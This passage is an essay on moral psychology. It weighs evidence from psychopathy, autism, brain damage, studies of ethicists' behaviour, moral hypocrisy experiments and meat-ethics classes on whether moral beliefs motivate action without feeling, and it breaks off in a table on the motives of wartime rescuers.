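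*Beyond Trolleyology* describes a more direct comparison. Some American participants recruited online said whether they personally found an action in a moral dilemma acceptable, and others said whether society would. If psychopathic people merely misunderstood what society condemns, psychopathic traits should affect both answers equally. The results suggested that such people differ from other people both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

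This weakens the claim that psychopaths are amoralists. A psychopath who says that theft is wrong may mean only that others think so, as the philosopher R. M. Hare suggested of many amoralists. If so, his indifference is compatible with motivational internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements always motivate. Some psychopathic people may still be true amoralists, but a correct answer on a test is not enough to identify them.

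### A defect of feeling or of reasoning?

Blair explains psychopathy mainly by a lack of feeling. Most children find other people's distress unpleasant and so come to dislike the acts that cause it. A child who is not bothered by the distress will learn that adults forbid hitting, but will not come to dislike it. Some evidence fits this explanation well. In three studies, psychopathy impaired people's judgements about causing others fear but hardly affected their judgements about causing physical harm. People can know from general knowledge that a broken arm is bad, but may need empathy to appreciate how bad it is to be frightened.

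Other evidence suggests that the emotional traits are only part of the problem. When 100 male offenders ranked crimes by how much punishment they deserved, those with more manipulative and callous traits ranked them better. The other main group of traits on the checklist, which includes impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour, was associated with worse rankings. The two effects cancelled out, so total scores seemed to make no difference. A group of "psychopaths" may therefore include some people who understand morality well but feel little, and others who feel more but reason poorly or act impulsively.

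Some psychopathic people may be able to empathise more than they usually do. In *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy* (2013), Harma Meffert and colleagues showed films of hands touching, hurting or rejecting one another to psychopathic offenders and a comparison group. Brain areas involved in sharing others' experiences were less active in the offenders. The difference became much smaller when the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films felt. Brain activity is an indirect measure of empathy, but the result suggests that the offenders lacked the habit of empathising more than the ability to do it.

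The philosopher Jeanette Kennett puts more of the blame on reasoning. Cleckley's patients often ruined their own lives for very little, for instance by stealing things they did not need and were likely to get caught with. They neglected their own future as well as other people's welfare. Kennett argues that such people barely respond to reasons of any kind, because they do not treat their long-term aims as giving them reasons to act. Blair's explanation does not cover this imprudence as easily, since looking after oneself does not require sympathy. But weak emotions might cause both failures, because a person who feels little fear of prison and little pity for a victim has less to stop him from harming himself or others.

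### Doubts about the diagnosis

Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, who studies the use of evidence in criminal justice, doubts that psychopathy research describes a real type of person. In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), Larsen argues that the legal system has misused the diagnosis. In an earlier systematic review, *Are Psychopathy Checklist (PCL) Psychopaths Dangerous, Untreatable, and Without Conscience?*, Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths (2020) examined whether checklist scores predict crime, poor treatment results and a lack of conscience. They found no consistent, well-replicated evidence of deficits in moral judgement.

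An article excerpted on the blog Ethical Psychology disputes part of this conclusion, objecting that the review covered only traditional moral dilemmas. Newer methods measure people's sensitivity to consequences separately from their respect for moral norms. In studies using these methods, people with psychopathic traits respond quite differently from others, especially in how far they follow norms. *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, a review and meta-analysis, also describes psychopathic traits as fairly stable through life and predictive of later outcomes that matter to criminal justice. However, the checklist has an unfair advantage in predicting crime because it gives points for past offences, which help predict future offences in anyone.

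The belief that psychopaths are untreatable is probably wrong as well. Michael Caldwell and colleagues (2006) followed young offenders with psychopathic features who had received either intensive treatment at the Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in Wisconsin or the usual treatment in an ordinary institution. Those from Mendota committed fewer violent offences afterwards, although the researchers had not assigned them to the centre at random. Staff there rewarded good behaviour with privileges, often day by day. The improvement shows that the young men's conduct could change, but because frequent rewards are an external incentive, it is little evidence of whether they came to act on moral judgements.

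### Kennett's argument from autism

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Kennett used autism to challenge Hume's view that morality depends on sympathy. Psychopaths seem to lack empathy and often treat people badly, which appears to support Hume. Kennett replied that many autistic people are conscientious even though, as most psychologists then believed, they also lack empathy. They worry about whether they have hurt someone, try to find out what others need, and hold themselves to moral rules. Kennett concluded that a lack of empathy can't be what makes psychopaths amoral.

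Kennett drew on accounts of autistic people such as Temple Grandin, who designs equipment for handling livestock humanely, and the writer Jim Sinclair. Both described having to work out by observation and reasoning what other people seem to understand at once. Kennett concluded that the core of moral agency is a reverence for reasons, by which she meant a readiness to do something because one sees a reason to do it. Her conscientious autistic person resembles Kant's grieving philanthropist but is in one way a better example, because the philanthropist had felt sympathy for years, whereas an autistic person, on her account, would never have had the usual kind.

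Victoria McGeer argued in *Varieties of Moral Agency* (2008) that a feeling other than empathy can motivate autistic people to act morally. She distinguished three concerns that can lead people to morality: compassion for others, an interest in one's place in society, and a wish for the world to have order and meaning. Many autistic people find social life confusing and clear rules reassuring. McGeer suggested that this need for order can grow into a passion for moral order, so that unfairness disturbs them because things are not as they should be. Reverence for reasons would then be a human passion too, and Hume would have been right that morality requires passion but wrong about which one.

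The two accounts predict different behaviour when there is a good reason to break a rule. Suppose an autistic woman always keeps her appointments, and on the way to one she finds an injured cyclist. If she mainly loves order, staying to help should be hard for her, and she may be upset afterwards about missing the appointment. If she mainly respects reasons, she should see that the cyclist matters more and stay without much difficulty. Autistic people surely differ in this, as others do. And if she does stay, it may instead be because she feels sorry for the cyclist.

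### Autistic people's empathy

Neither Kennett nor McGeer gave much weight to that last possibility, but later research has made it hard to ignore. In 2008 Isabel Dziobek and colleagues showed photographs of people in emotional situations to a small group of adults with Asperger syndrome, then a separate diagnosis within autism. The participants were worse than others at identifying what the people felt, but reported just as much feeling for them. In *Feeling, caring, knowing* (2010), Alice Jones and colleagues found that boys with psychopathic tendencies could work out what others thought but cared less about their distress. Autistic boys had trouble working out what others thought, but cared roughly as much as other boys did.

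Some autistic people share others' feelings less than average, but autism may not be the cause. About half of autistic people have alexithymia, a difficulty in recognising and describing one's own emotions, which also occurs in non-autistic people. Geoffrey Bird and colleagues (2010) measured brain responses to another person's pain and found that weaker responses were associated with alexithymia, not with autism itself.

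Non-autistic people often fail to understand autistic people too. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, called this mutual failure the "double empathy problem" in 2012. Psychologists had treated only autistic people's failure as a symptom. Rosanna Edey and colleagues (2016) tested the idea by asking autistic and non-autistic people to move two triangles so that they seemed, for example, to be mocking or coaxing each other. Non-autistic viewers were worse at interpreting the animations when an autistic person had made them.

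The evidence that autistic people understand one another particularly well is weaker. Catherine Crompton and colleagues (2020) had people pass a story along a chain and found that mixed chains of autistic and non-autistic people lost more details than chains of either group alone. A larger study by Crompton's team in 2025 did not find this difference.

Kennett's argument therefore needs a different conclusion. Conscientious autistic people show that someone can act well without an easy, intuitive grasp of what others think, because they can ask, observe and reason instead. But most of them do feel for others, so their behaviour doesn't show that someone can act well without that feeling.

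### Refusing to profit from a bad cause

Yang Hu and colleagues (2021) tested how autistic people act when doing right is costly. In *Right Temporoparietal Junction Underlies Avoidance of Moral Transgression in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, they gave autistic and non-autistic participants two kinds of choice. In one, participants could give up money so that a good cause would receive some. In the other, they could gain money if they let a bad cause benefit too. Participants made some choices in private and others in front of an observer.

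The autistic participants were much more likely to refuse money that came with a benefit to the bad cause. A mathematical model of their choices suggested that they judged the bad consequences more severely and followed a rule against serving the cause. Hu's team described them as inflexible for keeping to a moral rule at their own expense. This criticism is odd, because people usually admire someone who turns down dirty money, and the amounts offered gave nobody a good reason to accept it.

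The refusals fit Kennett's account, because the participants acted on a moral consideration against their own interest. They also fit McGeer's, since a person with a passion for moral order would hate to profit from something wrong. Participants might equally have refused out of concern for the people the bad cause would hurt. The experiment did not vary how much participants felt for the victims, so we can't tell which motive was at work.

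In *Insensitivity to social reputation in autism* (2011), Keise Izuma and colleagues let people donate to charity either alone or with someone watching. Non-autistic participants gave more when someone was watching, but autistic participants gave about the same amount either way. They had noticed the observer, since both groups did better on an attention task when someone was there. The sample was very small, and many autistic people say they care a great deal about what others think. Still, the autistic participants donated even though being watched didn't increase their giving, which suggests that at least one social drive, the wish for approval, is not necessary for generosity.

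### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient, Elliot, who had been a good husband and a successful businessman until surgeons removed a tumour and some damaged tissue from the front of his brain. His intelligence and memory remained excellent, but he could no longer organise his working day. He lost his job, put his savings into a bad business venture and went through two divorces. He talked about all this calmly, as if it had happened to somebody else. Elliot still did very well on a test of moral reasoning, in which people explain, for example, whether a man should steal a drug that could save his dying wife.

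Roskies argued in 2003 that such patients are counterexamples to motivational internalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought they had learned moral language normally before their injuries, still used it correctly and made the same judgements as other people. Yet they often failed to act on these judgements. When they saw emotionally charged pictures, they did not show the slight increase in sweating that most people do, and Roskies took this as evidence that they lacked motivation.

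The skin measurements are weak evidence for that conclusion. Sweating shows arousal, and people can have a motive without becoming aroused. Lewis's voter, for example, had only a cold desire to hire the better philosopher, and he presumably would not have sweated. Damasio's team also found that the patients did respond to the pictures when they had to describe them aloud, so they may react normally when something makes them pay attention to what they see.

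Critics have also questioned whether these patients make the relevant judgements. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine noted that most tests ask what a person in a story should do. As May explains, an internalist may say that judgements motivate only when people make them about themselves in their actual situation, and these patients seem to find such judgements difficult. Elliot could list many sensible responses to a social problem, but after one session he said he still would not know what to do. If he never concluded that he ought to do a particular thing now, he did not fail to act on his own judgement.

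Their judgements about other people may not even be normal. Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) found that patients with ventromedial damage answered most moral questions as others did, but were more willing to approve of direct harm that would save several people, such as smothering a crying baby so that enemy soldiers do not find a group in hiding. The psychopathic offenders in the Dutch study, given the same dilemmas, showed no clear difference of this kind. So a weak emotional response does not always affect judgement in the same way, and researchers cannot treat the two groups as versions of one condition.

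The age at which the damage occurs seems to matter a lot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who suffer it early in life may become violent, while those who suffer it as adults do not. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered such damage before they were sixteen months old. Both lied, stole and showed no remorse. Their moral reasoning was also poor and mostly about avoiding punishment. They had apparently needed normal emotions to learn morality.

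Patients injured later in life may avoid violence because their moral judgements still motivate them a little, which would save internalism. They may also avoid it out of habit. Schopenhauer thought that principles store what compassion has supplied, and Elliot's decent behaviour towards strangers could come from such a store, built up over thirty-odd years of ordinary feeling. Roskies acknowledged in 2007 that nobody had yet run the best-designed tests of these patients.

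### Why none of them is reason without feeling

Elliot and the psychopathic offenders show that people can know the accepted moral rules, and apply them to stories, without reliably behaving well. The autistic participants show that people can behave well even when understanding others takes effort and being watched doesn't change what they do. Knowing what others feel and caring about it are therefore separate abilities, and caring seems to matter more for how people behave.

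Testing whether moral judgement alone can lead people to act well would require someone who has never felt concern, guilt or a wish for approval, but who reasons well and sincerely judges that some acts are wrong. Psychopathic offenders may come closest to lacking these feelings, but they often reason badly about their own lives and may not accept the rules they recite. Most autistic people sincerely accept moral rules, but they also feel concern. Elliot had normal emotions when he learned his morality and lost some of them later.

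He also managed his own affairs as badly as his duties to other people. He knew that the business venture was risky and that he needed the money. If emotion helps people act on any conclusion, including one about their own savings, his failures do not show that moral judgements are especially weak or that acting on them requires a drive to do good.

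## Do moral beliefs and arguments change what people do?

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg believed that people who understand morality well enough will act on it. "He who knows the good chooses the good", he wrote in 1981. Patients and offenders have not provided a clean test of this, and ordinary people cannot either, because they have moral feelings as well as beliefs. But researchers can check whether people with different moral beliefs behave differently, and whether an argument that changes people's beliefs also changes their behaviour.

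### Moral reasoning and moral identity

To measure moral reasoning, Kohlberg asked interviewees what someone in a difficult position ought to do and why, and used their reasons to place them at one of six stages of development. In *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), the psychologist Augusto Blasi reviewed research comparing moral reasoning with delinquency, honesty, altruism and conformity. He found that better reasoning generally went with better behaviour, but that the evidence needed qualifying in every area. *Phronesis and the knowledge-action gap in moral psychology and moral education* (Darnell, Gulliford and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual summary of his work, that moral reasoning accounts for about 10% of the variation in moral behaviour. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32.

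Kohlberg's interviews measure how people justify their conclusions rather than what they conclude. Two people at the same stage may disagree about whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife. Knowing someone's stage therefore doesn't help us much in predicting whether she will do what she concludes she ought to do.

Blasi suggested that a moral judgement leads to action in several steps. A person first judges that an act is right, and then judges whether it is her responsibility to do it. A man may sincerely think that somebody ought to visit the widow next door and still leave it to the other neighbours. The judgement of responsibility depends partly on moral identity, meaning how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of who they are. Finally, the person acts because she wants to be consistent with her idea of herself. If Blasi is right, moral judgement leads to action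 only when combined with another motive, the wish to be true to oneself.

Moral identity predicts behaviour, but only modestly. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, combined 111 studies and found a correlation of 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in behaviour. The correlation was 0.25 in studies that relied entirely on what people said about themselves, and 0.11 in studies that measured moral identity indirectly or tried to bring it to mind. They concluded that moral identity predicts moral action no better than other psychological measures.

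These studies also probably did not measure a belief. In the most common questionnaire, people imagine someone who is caring, fair, honest and so on, and then rate statements such as "I strongly desire to have these characteristics", so a high score reflects a desire to be good. People with high scores also tend to have stronger moral emotions. *Linking moral identity with moral emotions* (Lefebvre and Krettenauer, 2019) found a correlation of 0.38 with people's general tendency to feel such emotions, and 0.24 with what they felt at a particular time.

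### Ethics professors

If thinking carefully about morality made people behave better, professional ethicists should behave unusually well. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have spent years checking whether they do. In *The Behavior of Ethicists* (2014), they describe how they looked up missing library books, consulted voting records and listened for slammed doors at philosophy conferences. They also sent professors emails that seemed to come from undergraduates. Ethicists answered 62%, other philosophers 59% and professors in other fields 58%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ethics books were more likely to be missing from libraries than other philosophy books (8.5% compared with 5.7%).

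Schwitzgebel and Rust combined 17 measures of behaviour, weighted equally. Ethicists did the worse thing 30.1% of the time, and other philosophers did so 31.0% of the time. Some of the measures are trivial, and people may disagree about whether professors have a duty to pay dues to a professional society. Ethicists might also be kinder to their children or braver under a dictatorship, which measures such as library records would not detect.

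Their survey of 573 professors is more relevant because it also covered the professors' beliefs. Ethicists held stricter views overall than the other professors, and the groups differed most over eating meat and giving to charity.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Professors in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate such meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
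| Said they ate it at no meals in a week | 27% | 20% | 14% |

About a third of the ethicists must have thought that eating meat regularly was bad while still eating some, since 60% rated it as bad and only 27% said they ate no meat. A few of these may have eaten it too rarely to count as regular meat-eaters. The figures for the last evening meal do not prove that any ethicist was inconsistent, because the 37% who ate meat could all have been among the 40% who did not rate it as bad. But ethicists were 15 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to disapprove of eating meat, and they were no less likely to have eaten it at that meal.

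Ethicists were not clearly better at living by their own views either. Across all the issues, the correlation between a professor's opinions and behaviour was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for professors in other fields. Ethicists voted more consistently with their opinions than those professors did, but their opinions about how much to give to charity were less closely related to what they gave.

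Researchers later repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better than other academics on most issues, except that they disapproved more of eating meat and reported eating less of it. They may have found this view easier to follow than others because vegetarian food is cheap and widely available. But the difference in meat consumption between American and European professors was much larger than the difference between ethicists and their colleagues in either place. The eating habits of the people around them may have influenced professors more than philosophical training did.

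Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, see these findings as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning has much power over moral behaviour. But the comparison cannot show how the same people would have behaved in another career. Someone might go into ethics because she finds it hard to be good, and her studies might bring her up to average. Schwitzgebel has also suggested that most people aim to be about as good as their peers, not good by an absolute standard. If so, an ethicist who decides that eating meat is wrong can keep eating it without much guilt as long as her colleagues do. Her new belief would change her opinion of everyone's conduct, including her own, but wouldn't make her want to behave better than her peers.

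### A coin that nearly always favours its owner

Daniel Batson, who ran the empathy experiments in which Elaine received electric shocks, also studied whether people want to be moral or only to appear so. He and his colleagues told each participant to assign one of two tasks to themselves and the other to somebody they would not meet. Only one task offered a chance to win raffle tickets. In the first study of *In a very different voice* (1997), 16 of 20 people took that task for themselves. Only one of them later said that this was the moral thing to do.

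In the next study, Batson suggested flipping a coin as a fair way to decide. Ten of the 20 participants did so, and nine of those ten ended up with the better task. If all ten had obeyed the coin, a result at least this favourable had only about a 1% chance of happening, so some of them had evidently ignored the coin or flipped it again. In a third study, people could let the experimenter decide, and they were more willing to accept the decision when it gave them the better task.

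Batson called this motive moral hypocrisy, the aim of appearing moral while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires. He contrasted it with moral integrity, the aim of actually being moral. In *Moral masquerades*, Batson (2008) reported that years of such experiments had produced considerable evidence of hypocrisy and little of integrity. Even asking people to imagine themselves in the other person's place had limited effects.

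A person who cheats on a coin flip may be trying to fool himself as well as others. In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) considered whether he does this by misremembering what he did as fair or by avoiding a comparison with his standards. They found evidence for the second. Participants who flipped the coin no longer favoured themselves when they sat in front of a mirror, which tends to make people compare themselves with their standards. So a moral standard may influence people more when something makes them apply it to what they are doing, though the mirror could also have reminded participants of how they looked to others.

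In two later studies, Batson found no evidence that people falsified the coin flip because they weren't thinking about social standards. But other researchers doubt that much self-deception is involved. In three studies with 256 people, *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* found that participants would let an apparently fair coin decide their payoffs only if they could fudge the result. People who believed in their own fairness should have been just as willing to accept a flip they couldn't rig. The hypocrites also tended to value conformity, which suggests that they cared what others thought of them.

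Condemning other people is no better a sign of integrity. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (2025) describes a laboratory study of the rule against harming others for personal gain. People who blamed others more hypocritically were less willing to make an effort for someone else.

Batson's participants could tell which choice was fair, but a few raffle tickets were enough to outweigh that judgement. Kohlberg's claim seems to describe these people poorly. However, the studies were small, and the other person lost very little. Someone might cheat a stranger out of a raffle ticket but still return a lost wallet, because they judge keeping the wallet to be a more serious wrong.

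### Separating beliefs from feelings

When people act on their moral beliefs, they usually also have feelings that favour the same action, as Roberta did after seeing the film about textile workers. In *Do Moral Beliefs Motivate Action?*, Díaz (2023) measured beliefs and feelings separately in several hundred people to try to find out which of the two motivates them. Because the groups were large, he could expect other motives, such as dislike of charities, to mostly balance out.

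Díaz wrote statements in pairs, one about a belief and one about an emotion. One pair was "I believe we should look after those who are vulnerable" and "I feel admiration for people who help the weak and needy". Participants rated how far each statement was true of them. The other emotions were guilt, outrage, disgust and, in the later studies, gratitude. He chose emotions instead of desires because most Humeans regard the two as closely connected. He then used multiple regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one variable while holding others constant.

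His first study took place during the COVID-19 pandemic. He asked 170 people how much effort they had made in the past week, and how much they planned to make in the next, to avoid close contact, wash their hands, cover coughs and wear a face covering. In the other two studies, each participant received ten raffle tickets and could give any number of them to another person, who had none. The prize was £10 in Study 2a and £300 in Study 2b.

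The table shows how much the outcome rose with each additional point on the six-point scales for beliefs and emotions. Bold figures are statistically significant.

| Study | Outcome | Beliefs alone | Beliefs, holding emotions constant | Emotions, holding beliefs constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (170 people) | Past precautions, from 1 to 7 | **0.49** | 0.15 | **0.38** |
| 1 (170 people) | Planned precautions, from 1 to 7 | **0.49** | −0.01 | **0.57** |
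| 2a (298 people, £10 prize) | Tickets given, from 0 to 10 | **0.61** | **0.62** | −0.03 |
| 2b (294 people, £300 prize) | Tickets given, from 0 to 10 | 0.26 | −0.35 | **1.07** |

In Study 1, people with stronger beliefs about harm took more precautions. But when Díaz compared people with equally strong emotions, their beliefs made no clear difference. When people could give tickets for a £10 prize, beliefs predicted giving and emotions did not. When the prize was £300, emotions did predict giving. Among people with the same beliefs, those who scored one point higher on emotion gave about one more ticket.

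Díaz offers two explanations for the difference between the raffles. The first is that people with little at stake may not care how they divide the tickets. They had just told the researcher that fairness mattered to them, so they may have given tickets to avoid feeling inconsistent, in which case the belief itself would not have motivated them. The second is that moral beliefs may motivate people, but too weakly to make a difference when there is much to lose. Díaz points out that competing motives are nearly always present in real life, so even then moral beliefs would hardly ever affect what people do.

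### What the regression leaves open

The main difficulty with Díaz's conclusion is that he measured beliefs and emotions at the same time and manipulated neither. Suppose a woman comes to believe that unfairness is wrong, and this belief makes her feel guilty when she is unfair, so she shares her tickets. A regression that compares her only with people who feel equally guilty would remove the belief's effect through guilt, and the belief would seem to do nothing. Many opponents of the Humean theory, including Kant and Thomas Nagel, think moral beliefs work in roughly this way. Díaz's results are evidence against the view that moral beliefs move people without any feeling, but not against the view that they move people by causing feelings.

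He reports that the beliefs and emotions were distinct enough for the method to work. But his test would have indicated a problem only if they shared at least 80% of their variation, so they could still have been closely related. The wording makes this likely, because a person who feels outraged when someone denies other people's rights almost certainly believes that doing so is wrong. If one person is outraged and another merely agrees that it is wrong, the emotion scale may have measured how strongly each of them holds the belief.

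The paired statements also differ in whose behaviour they describe. For fairness, one belief is that people should avoid unfairness, while the paired emotion is guilt when "I am unfair in my actions". Only the guilt statement is specifically about the participant's own behaviour, which is what the raffle measured. A participant might score highly for emotion because she applies her principles to herself, which Blasi would have expected to affect how she acts. A better comparison for the guilt statement would be the belief that it is wrong for *me* to be unfair.

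In Study 1, the belief questions were also less consistent with one another than the emotion questions, with reliability scores of 0.59 and 0.74 respectively. When a regression includes two related measures, the less reliable one tends to look like the weaker predictor. The two scales were about equally reliable in the raffle studies, so this problem does not affect the £300 result.

The contrast between the raffles is harder to dismiss as chance. The differences between the two studies in the last two columns of the table are each about three times their standard error, calculated from the standard errors in the paper. But Díaz recruited the groups separately and did not assign people to a prize at random. Participants in the £10 study were 45 on average and 51% were women, while those in the £300 study were 30 on average and 70% were women. He found that taking account of gender did not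 change the £300 result, but age could still explain the contrast. If emotions influence younger people's giving more, the size of the prize may have had no effect.

Even if Díaz is right, his studies do not show that people need empathy. Participants rated their admiration, guilt, outrage, disgust and gratitude, not how much they shared or cared about the feelings of the person who might get the tickets. Guilt is one of the social drives, and outrage at injustice is closer to what Jesse Prinz recommends in place of empathy. The results would fit the view that morality needs emotions but does not need empathy.

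### May's reading of the evidence

The philosopher Joshua May gives moral beliefs a larger role in motivation. His survey of moral psychology includes the example of a man who lends his sister money because he believes he should. May argues that the only earlier desire a Humean can easily point to is the man's desire to do whatever he thinks he should. A rationalist does not need to assume that he has this desire.

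Some philosophers think neuroscience favours the Humean view. The brain's reward system seems to be essential for normal motivation and to be where people's most basic desires are located. Actions that bypass it include habits and the tics of Tourette's syndrome, which are poor models for moral conduct. May replies that the desire behind a moral action could still have come from the moral belief, a possibility that Michael Smith's argument also leaves open.

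In *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), May argues that moral beliefs influence much of people's bad behaviour too. People who do wrong often look for a way to justify it to themselves first, which would be pointless if their moral judgements had no influence on them. In Batson's coin experiment, for example, a person who didn't care about fairness could simply have taken the better task, as many did. Someone who flipped the coin and then found a reason to flip it again wanted an excuse for doing what they thought was wrong.

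This is a fair point against the claim that moral beliefs do nothing, but a weaker argument that they motivate people on their own, because an excuse can also protect someone from guilt or from other people's disapproval. The participants who refused a coin when they could not cheat seem to have been protecting their reputations. Both sides can also explain Díaz's results, since a Humean will say the emotions came first and May can say the beliefs produced them. To make progress, researchers have to change a belief and see what follows.

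### A class on the ethics of meat

The ethics professors Schwitzgebel and Rust studied had chosen their subject. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, the philosopher Brad Cokelet and Peter Singer instead randomly assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Each student read a philosophical article, could watch a related video, and took part in a 50-minute discussion.

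The researchers then examined 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from 495 of the students. Among students who had the lesson on meat, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% before the lesson to 45% afterwards. Among students who studied charity instead, it stayed at 52%. The lesson on meat also affected opinions. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others.

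This is better evidence than a correlation, because random assignment should have made the two groups similar at the start and the receipts don't depend on anyone's honesty. It shows that ordinary moral instruction can change what people buy, but not that the students' new beliefs caused the change. The students had also spent nearly an hour with a teaching assistant and other students, some of whom may have been vegetarians, and some had watched a video. A student who disliked ordering a burger in front of a classmate might have bought less meat without changing her mind.

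The same researchers tested the video's effect separately in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021). In this study, 730 students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels, and half also watched the video, which included footage of factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. Among the 113 students with usable receipts, the share of purchases that contained meat fell from 30% to 23%. Neither change was detectably greater among students who had watched the video.

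If Sinhababu is right about Roberta, vivid images should have made a difference, because he thinks they activate desires people already have. The article and discussion seem to have had as much effect without them. But 113 students are too few to rule out a moderate effect of the film, and a written argument about farming can also make readers picture the animals. This study also had no comparison group that studied another topic, so other events during the term might explain part of the fall in meat purchases.

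Most attempts to reduce meat eating achieve much less. In *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (2025), Seth Ariel Green, Benny Smith and Maya Mathur combined 112 interventions from randomised trials with about 87,000 participants. They included only trials that measured what people ate or bought, not just what they intended to do. Some interventions used arguments or information, and others changed menus or appealed to social norms. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person who received an intervention would eat less meat than about 53% of people who received none, instead of 50%.

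Interventions against red and processed meat had a larger average effect, 0.25 standard deviations. It is unclear whether people then ate more chicken or fish instead, which would help their health but might not help animals. A chicken provides far less meat than a cow, so someone who gives up beef for chicken because she cares about animals could cause more of them to suffer. A sincere moral belief does not guarantee a good result if the person doesn't know what effects her choices have.

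### Arguments for giving money away

Meat eating is a habit, and people might more easily follow an argument when they have to act on it only once. Matthew Lindauer and colleagues compared arguments with emotional appeals in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (2020). Their rational appeal was based on Singer's case of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Most people think they should save the child even if it ruins their clothes, and Singer argues that they have the same duty to save distant children when it costs them no more. The researchers added that people may favour nearby victims only because of how human psychology evolved, and that this is not a good reason to ignore distant ones. The emotional appeal used a picture of a single child in need.

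Both appeals increased donations, which surprised those who believe that only emotion persuades people to give. The researchers found no significant difference between the two appeals. They had expected a combination to work better than either alone, but it did not do significantly better. The lack of a significant difference does not show that the two appeals are equally effective, and the evidence that a picture of one child is especially effective has since weakened.

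Later experiments gave weaker evidence that arguments increase giving. In *Engaging charitable giving* (2022), Schwitzgebel, Christopher McVey and May gave online participants either philosophical arguments for giving, a story about a child whose life donations had improved, both, or an unrelated or neutral text. In most of the experiments, participants had a chance of winning money and could donate part of it. Those who read the story, with or without the arguments, tended to give about a dollar more than those who read only the arguments or the neutral text. The story seemed to work by absorbing readers in its events.

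A good argument can have a larger effect. In 2020 Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman held a contest for the philosophical argument that would best persuade people to donate. Lindauer and Singer won with a short text about trachoma, a disease that blinds people in poor countries. As little as $25 can prevent a case of blindness. Most parents would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight if they could afford it, and Lindauer and Singer argue that other children's suffering must matter more than a thousandth as much as their own child's. People who read the text gave about $4 out of a possible $10, compared with about $2.60 in a control group.

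These are small sums from money that participants had not yet won, so the experiments resemble Díaz's £10 raffle more than a serious sacrifice. A few people give away a large part of their income after reading Singer, but they are so rare that we can learn little about them from the average donation in an online experiment.

### Existing concerns and new ones

An argument could change what people do by showing them how to satisfy a desire they already have, or by leading them to care about something that did not matter to them before. Only the second would support Nagel and Darwall's view that a moral judgement can create motivation.

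The text about trachoma starts from people's love for their own children, one of their strongest concerns. Readers then learn that a small sum can prevent blindness, and only have to agree that strangers matter to some degree. Rachels's argument similarly relies on the principle that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason. Most students already accept this principle but may not know how much pain producing their food causes. A Humean can explain both arguments as giving new information to people who already dislike suffering.

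Factual information can change people's diets without any moral argument. In *Eating to save the planet* (2020), Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante tested a talk on how eating meat affects the climate and people's health. Students who heard it became about five percentage points less likely to buy a meal with meat, and a follow-up found that they were still buying less meat three years later. The effect was not much smaller than the ethics class's. Nobody had told the students at the talk that they should care about the climate or their health, but presumably they already did.

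The shallow pond argument is harder to explain in this way. A reader who feels no concern for distant children already knows that they are hungry and that charities exist. He learns from the argument that his reasons for saving the child in front of him apply to them as well. If he then begins to care about them, his judgement about consistency seems to have produced the concern. A Humean would reply that the reader had always wanted children not to die, and that distance had merely kept this desire from becoming active. The added point about evolution gives him a reason to distrust his own indifference, but no new information about the children.

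An experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers would measure how much each person cares about distant children, perhaps from earlier donations or from how much effort they will make to help one. They would then give some people only facts about what a donation achieves, and others only the argument from consistency. If arguments merely inform existing concerns, people who cared more at the start should respond more, and those who didn't care at all should give nothing. If the argument from consistency also led people who had shown no concern to donate, Humeans would need to explain this by some other desire, such as a general wish to be consistent. They would also need evidence for that desire besides the donations.

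## What moved people who helped strangers at great cost?

Experiments on moral arguments usually involve a few dollars, and even a weak motive may lead someone to give that much. Researchers have therefore also studied people who risked their lives, gave up a kidney or gave away much of their income for strangers. Einolf (2010) accepts that the emotional reward of helping may explain acts that take little effort or risk, but thinks it can't adequately explain sacrifices like these. A large sacrifice also makes it less likely that someone helped only to look good, but it doesn't show whether they acted from concern for others or from a judgement about what was right.

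### Rescuers of Jews in Nazi-occupied Europe

The sociologist Samuel Oliner survived the Holocaust as a boy because a Polish Catholic woman taught him to pass as a Christian. He and Pearl Oliner later led the best-known study of people like her, *The Altruistic Personality* (1988). Their team interviewed 406 rescuers, 150 survivors and a comparison group of 126 people who had lived in the same places during the war and resembled the rescuers in age, sex and education. In the comparison group, 53 people said they had resisted the Nazis or helped Jews in some way, so not all of the group were bystanders. According to Cal Poly Humboldt, the institute that the Oliners founded calls an act altruistic only if it is voluntary, aims to help another person, involves high risk or sacrifice and brings no external reward, so hiding Jews for money would not qualify.

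The Oliners sorted rescuers by what had prompted their first act of help.

| Motive | Share of rescuers | What prompted the first act |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 37% | Meeting someone in distress, or hearing about them |
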